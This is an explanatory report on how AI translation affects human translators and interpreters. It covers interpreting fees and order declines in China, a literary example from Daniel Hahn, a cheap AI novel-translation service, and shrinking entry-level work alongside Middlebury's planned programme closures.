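Customers still pay high fees for expert medical interpreting. Anna, whom Huxiu interviewed, runs a translation company that focuses on medicine. It can charge 8,000 yuan for a full day of high-end interpreting, compared with 3,500 yuan a day in 2017. She uses AI to save time but thinks it can't replace people in confidential meetings or when participants interrupt and respond to one another. But her company's annual income, at 600,000 to 700,000 yuan, is slightly lower than before the pandemic, so higher fees haven't made up for all the lost work.

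Cheap AI subtitles have replaced live interpreters at many small and medium-sized events. According to Huxiu, interpreting orders have fallen by 20% or more. Even so, 73% of the customers in the Chinese industry report still wanted in-person interpreting, while 52% wanted AI translation.

Literary translators have to make choices that depend on the whole book. *More on AI Translation* (languagehat, 2025) quotes an example from the translator Daniel Hahn, the French question "T'es fatigué, toi?" ("Are you tired?"). A French reader can tell from the wording that the person addressed is male and, in Hahn's text, that two characters have become less formal with each other. English has no direct equivalent for either, so the translator has to decide whether to convey them some other way. The same post describes a British company that offers to translate a novel by AI for $100. A publisher who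 could never have afforded a human translator might accept the result without taking work from anyone, but a translator would lose work if a publisher used the service instead of hiring one.

Experienced specialists have also kept more of their work than beginners. According to Huxiu, customers in China now choose translators with years of experience, while the simple jobs newcomers used to learn on have become scarce or pay very little. The Middlebury Institute in Monterey, California, one of the best-known translation schools, plans to close its in-person graduate programmes in 2027. Fewer people may be able to become expert translators, even if demand for them lasts.
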